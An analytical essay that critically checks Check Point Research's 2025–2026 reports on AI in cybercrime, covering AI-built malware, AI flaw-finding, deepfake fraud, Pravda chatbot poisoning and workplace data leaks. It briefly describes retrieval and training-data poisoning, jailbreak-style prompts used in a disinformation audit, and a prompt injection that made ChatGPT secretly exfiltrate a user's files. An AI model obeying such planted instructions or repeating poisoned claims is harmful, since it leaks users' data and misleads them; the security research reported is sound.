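Like most AI-written malware, VoidLink's finished code contained no sign of how the developer had made it. Without the open directory, Check Point would probably still attribute it to a team. A mistake by the attacker also exposed the Mexican case, and Anthropic found the espionage campaign by monitoring its own service.

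Code sometimes does show signs that AI helped write it. In May 2026 Google's analysts reported the first zero-day exploit that they believed criminals had developed with AI. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.) It bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, provided the attacker already had a valid password. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations and included an official-looking severity score that the model had made up. Google had "high confidence" that AI was involved, and said its discovery of the exploit may have stopped a mass attack. But these signs, like the comments in FunkSec's code, were visible because the code was readable. An attacker can delete comments, and compiling code into a finished program normally removes them anyway.

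So the known cases are an unusual sample, mostly of attackers who were careless or whose AI provider was monitoring them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) acknowledges that most of the visible evidence comes from forums and involves fairly unsophisticated users, while more capable attackers leave "far fewer traces". Check Point Research ends its VoidLink post by asking how many other advanced frameworks AI has built without anyone noticing.

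The Check Point publications do not show how common AI-assisted attacks are, because none of them examines a representative set of attacks that includes those made without AI. The 2026 report recommends that analysts assume by default that AI was involved in attackers' tools, instead of waiting for proof. That may be sensible advice for a company preparing its defences, but it is no use for measuring a trend, because analysts who follow it would count attacks as AI-assisted without evidence.

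Google's analysts have a wider range of evidence because they can study misuse of Gemini and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were shifting towards the "industrial-scale application of generative models". But it also found that attackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. That use is closer to Finkelstein's earlier description of AI as a "force multiplier" than to his later one of AI as an "operator". Neither observation shows what share of attacks involves AI.

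### AI in defence

The 2025 report includes small demonstrations of AI helping defenders. The researchers gave ChatGPT a set of suspicious web addresses, and it recognised that one apparently meaningless string imitated the Argentine tax authority's site. ChatGPT also extracted technical details from one of Check Point's own malware reports. When asked who might be behind a backdoor (a program that gives attackers hidden access), it gave a "relatively accurate" lead. These examples show that a model can help with such work, but the researchers reported no error rates and no comparison with human analysts.

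A year later the defensive examples were much larger in scale. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small number of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public for fear of misuse. In its first month the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. It produced a working exploit at the first attempt in about 83% of cases. Google also uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another called CodeMender to repair them.

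An attacker can use a list of flaws as readily as a software maker can, and RAPTOR, an open-source framework that security researchers released in late 2025, produces both exploits and patches. But an attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched system, while a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine. Check Point Research argues that finding flaws is becoming easy and that the bottleneck is now how fast people can review and deploy fixes.

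Attackers can now turn a newly announced vulnerability into a working exploit within hours, according to the 2026 report. Governments have shortened their patching deadlines in response. The US cybersecurity agency CISA requires federal civilian agencies to fix certain highest-risk flaws within three days of disclosure. India's CERT-In advises organisations to contain and patch the most critical ones within 12 hours. Such short deadlines leave little time to test patches, and a faulty patch can take a system down.

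Neither report establishes whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Ten thousand discovered flaws can't be compared directly with nine hacked agencies, and discovering a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix. A useful comparison would measure the time from disclosure to first attack, the time until most systems are patched, and the number of organisations that attackers reach in between.

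## Deepfakes, chatbot disinformation and company data leaks: reported cases, outside studies and customer data

Much AI-enabled fraud leaves no malware for analysts to examine, so Check Point Research's account of faked identities relies mostly on news stories, court cases and other companies' investigations, plus criminal adverts. Its account of chatbot disinformation relies on an outside audit. It has large counts of its own only for data leaks.

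### The deepfake grid

In 2025 Check Point Research classified AI impersonation by medium (text, audio or video) and by three levels of automation. At the lowest level, criminals make the material in advance. At the middle level, they generate or alter it during a conversation, for instance by swapping a face on a live call. At the highest level, the software holds the conversation by itself. Check Point marked every combination except fully autonomous, interactive video as "already available in markets and exploited in the wild".

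The text example came from Check Point's own email product, which blocked thousands of sextortion emails (threats to release sexual material unless the recipient pays). Each email worded its deadline differently, such as "The hourglass is nearly empty for you", and none needed a link or attachment that a filter could recognise. The variety suggests that a language model wrote them, though simpler software can also swap phrases.

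For audio, the researchers cite scammers in Italy who imitated the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked his wealthy contacts for money to free hostages. At least one of them paid. Criminals could also buy phone systems that use AI to talk to victims, mostly to get one-time passwords for financial accounts. These cost about $20,000, or $500 plus $1.50 a minute. One seller told the researchers that the sellers write a "skeleton of a speech" and the AI improvises around it, and he gave them sample calls in Russian and Spanish. At $1.50 a minute, a ten-minute call costs $15, which may not be cheaper than hiring a caller in a low-wage country. Criminals probably buy these systems because one can speak many languages and make many calls at once.

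Pre-made video was already common. A fraud operation in Tbilisi used fake endorsements by the British television personalities Ben Fogle and Martin Lewis to promote cryptocurrency investments, and took $35 million from more than 6,000 people. The researchers' example of real-time video is the fraud against the British engineering firm Arup, which lost £20 million in early 2024 after an employee joined a video call with faked senior executives. But the researchers do not explain how the criminals made the video, and it may have been pre-made, since prepared footage can also be played on a live call. A clearer example of real-time video is a job interview in which an engineer noticed the candidate's face-swapping software.

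When Check Point Research reprinted the grid in 2026, it said a tick meant that the combination had appeared in a real incident "or was sold as a tool in criminal markets". The original description used "and" instead of "or", so the new standard is lower, and it fits the evidence better. For example, the 2025 report includes a seller, a price and some samples for the improvising phone system, but no named victim.

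### The digital-twin forecast

In April 2025, Finkelstein forecast digital twins that would imitate a particular person's thinking and behaviour as well as their face and voice. This went beyond the empty box in the grid, since autonomous video is only one of the things a digital twin would need. Check Point Research wrote in its unsigned summary that such video was "only advancements away".

Fifteen months later, the 2026 report still listed fully autonomous interactive video as not yet seen, but its new cases show progress in voice fraud. ATHR, a criminal service, uses AI agents to call customers of Google, Microsoft and Coinbase, take them through a fake account recovery and collect their passcodes. One criminal can run several calls at once, with no human caller. This is stronger evidence for autonomous audio than the 2025 adverts. But the agent poses as an anonymous support worker, so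 it doesn't have to imitate how a particular person thinks.

In the video cases, by contrast, a person usually does the talking. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia hire people they call "AI models" to talk to victims on romance and investment calls while software replaces the workers' faces. North Korean operatives use AI to invent job applicants and alter identity documents, but a real person does the job once a company hires the applicant. A North Korea-linked group known as UNC1069 has reportedly used deepfake video calls to trick cryptocurrency workers into giving up their credentials. The report does not say how much of the talking, if any, AI did on those calls.

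OPCOPRO, a fraud investigated by Check Point, comes closest to an artificial social world. Victims joined WhatsApp or Telegram groups of about 90 members, nearly all of them AI-generated "experts" and fellow investors who celebrated invented profits. These personas did not need to resemble anyone, since the victims had never met them. The fraud's apps, available in Google's and Apple's stores, displayed fake balances sent by a remote server.

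By July 2026 criminals had software that could hold a conversation without a person, and software that could give a person someone else's face. None of the report's cases combines the two into a replica of a known individual who thinks and reacts like the original. Finkelstein set no date, so his prediction hasn't missed a deadline, but "just around the corner" was premature. Fraudsters also had little reason to wait for such a replica, because a hired actor with someone else's face is good enough for a romance scam, and a bank customer will give a passcode to a stranger.

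### The 41% figure

The 2026 report concludes that a voice, face or live video can no longer serve as proof of identity. As evidence, it reports an experiment in which "even people trained to spot fake faces" recognised only about 41% of AI-generated faces, while ordinary viewers recognised about 30%. Check Point's press release, *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), calls the trained group "highly trained reviewers".

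The report links to a study of 125 people by Australian researchers. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes 36 of them as super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. But the percentages match a different experiment, from *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* by Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, super-recognisers who had received no training scored 41%.

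Gray and colleagues showed participants one face at a time and asked whether it was real. Untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes, and two groups of ordinary participants caught 31% and 30%. The researchers then gave new participants about five minutes of training on spotting faults such as a middle tooth or an odd hairline. Trained super-recognisers caught 64% and trained ordinary participants 51%. Check Point Research seems to have taken "super-recogniser" to mean someone with training, and so reported the result backwards.

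Still, the full results give some support to its pessimism. Someone who calls every face fake will catch every fake, so the researchers also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of fake faces called fake) − z(share of real faces called fake)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means people cannot tell the two kinds of face apart. Untrained super-recognisers scored 0.02 and untrained ordinary participants about −0.5. The negative score means that ordinary participants called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. Five minutes of training raised the super-recognisers' score to 0.74, but raised the ordinary participants' score only to about zero.

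All of this research used still pictures of people who do not exist, made with the image generator StyleGAN3. The results are relevant to OPCOPRO's invented investors, but they are little help in judging whether an employee would recognise a fake of a familiar manager on a video call. They also may not hold for other image generators. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used a newer type of generator, participants judged real faces to be real more often than synthetic ones. Participants in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also did better than chance at telling the two apart.

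### Pravda and the chatbots

Training-data poisoning, in which someone gets false material into the text used to train a model, can affect a chatbot's answers until developers retrain the model. Retrieval poisoning works only as long as the chatbot's web searches turn up the planted page.

The 2025 report presents Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, as a case of retrieval poisoning, and says that major chatbots repeated its stories about 33% of the time. Check Point took this figure from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and did no testing itself.

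NewsGuard's analysts chose 15 false claims that Pravda had spread, including one that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, and gave ten chatbots three prompts about each. The first asked about the claim neutrally, the second assumed it was true, and the third imitated a user who wanted to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing safety rules. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Answers that repeated a claim and added only a caveat counted as repeating it.

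The figure does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter Russian disinformation, because every question was about a claim that Pravda had spread and a third of the prompts were attempts to obtain misinformation. It also does not measure Pravda's influence. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to the network's false stories, and chatbots sometimes linked to Pravda while refuting it. Pravda may have contributed to more answers, since two of the ten chatbots never showed their sources. But Pravda republishes claims from Russian state media and other propagandists, so a chatbot could have found the same claims there.

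Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. Their own test was small and entirely in English, and they call it preliminary.

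The two tests' figures for links to Pravda are fairly close, at 12% and 8%. Their figures for how often chatbots repeated the claims differ far more. Differences in prompts, chatbots and scoring probably explain much of that gap.

Nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found came in answers to narrow questions on topics that reliable outlets had covered little or not at all, a gap they call a data void. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda because they find nothing better, and that successful manipulation would have shown up across all types of question. This is a good argument against training-data poisoning but less convincing against retrieval poisoning, because pages planted for chatbots to find would succeed first where they had no competition. An article on Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. *Talking points*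 (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of Russian state media in chatbot answers, cites earlier research indicating that hostile states may be targeting data voids deliberately.

In November, UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, published an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two prompts are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if debunkings that were missing in March had since been published.

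Check Point Research categorized Pravda correctly but overstated its effect by saying it "succeeded in infecting leading Western AI systems". In tests, chatbots sometimes pick up the network's stories on obscure subjects.

### High-risk prompts

Check Point's figures on data leaks come from products that monitor what customers' employees send to AI services. The share of prompts that it labels high-risk has risen in each publication:

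| Published | High-risk share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1 in 80 (1.25%) | "Recent months" |
| January 2026 | 1 in 41 (2.4%) | Apparently three months |
| July 2026 | From 2% to 4% | October 2025 to May 2026 |
| July 2026 | 3.45% | Average for January to May 2026 |

The January figure is from the company's general threat report, as summarised in TechIntelPro's *Check Point 2026 Report* (2026). In its own post about that report, Check Point Research says risky prompts increased by 97% in 2025. That is close to the rise from 1 in 80 to 1 in 41, so both figures probably describe the same change.

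The July report gives two different periods for the doubling of high-risk prompts. In his signed introduction, Finkelstein writes that they "doubled over the past year", and the press release calls this a year-on-year change. The chapter itself measures the doubling from October 2025 to May 2026, which is eight months. If the older figures are comparable, the increase over a full year should be larger, because the share more than tripled from 1.25% in early 2025 to 4% in May 2026. The report does not mention the 1.25% figure.

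If 2% and 4% are rounded to whole numbers, the real increase could be anywhere from about 40% to 200%.

The definition may also have changed. In 2025 Check Point defined high-risk prompts as those with a high risk of leaking sensitive data, and reported that a separate 7.5% of prompts contained "potentially sensitive" information. In 2026 it defined high-risk prompts as those that "include sensitive corporate, personal, or regulated data", and dropped the "potentially sensitive" category. Moving a little over a third of the potentially sensitive prompts into the high-risk group would alone have raised the high-risk share from 1.25% to 4%. The reports don't show whether Check Point did this.

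The reports also don't specify whether the sample included the same customers throughout. This matters because the rate varies so much by industry. In early 2026 it was 5.91% in business services and 0.65% in information technology. In a sample of prompts from only these two industries, the overall rate would double if the share from business services grew from about a quarter to just under two thirds, even if no employee behaved differently.

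Some of the shorter trends are weak too. Check Point Research highlights a 13% rise in Latin America, from 3.68% in January to 4.15% in May, but the rate stayed between 3.47% and 3.7% from February to April, so the whole increase came in May. The published figures do not show how much riskier the average prompt has become, though the use of AI at work has surely grown and has probably led people to send more sensitive material to AI services.

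### What "87–93% of organizations" means

The most alarming number in the chapter is that between 87% and 93% of organisations had at least one high-risk AI interaction every month. But a single busy user is enough to produce a result like that. The average user sent 70 prompts in May 2026. If each has a 3.45% chance of being high-risk, and the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a month is

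1 − (1 − 0.0345)^70 ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

A firm with 100 such users would send 7,000 prompts a month and could expect about 240 high-risk ones. On these assumptions, practically every firm of any size should have at least one, yet 7–13% had none. Perhaps Check Point monitors only a few people at some firms, or the flagged prompts come mostly from certain firms and kinds of work. Either way, the share of firms with at least one high-risk prompt is a poor measure of how careless companies are. The number of flagged prompts per employee, and how unevenly they are spread, would be more informative.

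A flagged prompt also does not prove a breach. The prompt may have gone to an AI service that the employer has approved and has a contract with, and outsiders may never see the text. The two chapters on company data give no error rate for the software that flags prompts, so readers cannot tell how many flagged prompts were harmless.

The 2026 report gives examples of how data sent to AI companies can leak. A leak at the consumer app Chat & Ask AI affected over 25 million people and roughly 300 million of their messages. Check Point's researchers also found a flaw in ChatGPT that let a malicious instruction secretly send out a user's messages and files through requests for internet addresses, which the system's safeguards did not block. They demonstrated it with a fake medical assistant that passed on a patient's details. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and the researchers saw no sign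 that anyone had exploited it. These cases show how a sensitive prompt could lead to a breach, but Check Point does not connect any of the prompts it flagged to a breach.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI makes such leaks harder to control because the employer has not approved the tool and may not know about it. If an employee pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, the company has no say in whether the provider trains a model on the text or how long the provider keeps it. New tools can also spread before administrators have assessed them. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, Check Point's systems recorded up to 432,000 related requests a week, followed by a steady decline.

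There is little evidence on how common shadow AI is. Finkelstein writes that the average organisation uses ten AI applications a month, "many operating outside any formal approval process", but the report does not say how many. Check Point's 2025 list of AI services included the writing assistant Grammarly and the translator DeepL. If the 2026 count is equally broad, ten is not surprising. The report also cites an outside study in which about one in five organisations had company data exposed through employees' personal AI accounts.

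Check Point's data are probably incomplete, since a product that monitors company devices and networks cannot detect what an employee types into a private phone at home. Approved tools also carry risks. In a demonstration cited in the 2026 report, researchers asked ChatGPT one ordinary question through a company-approved connection to Google Drive, and it retrieved more than 400 sensitive files in under a second.
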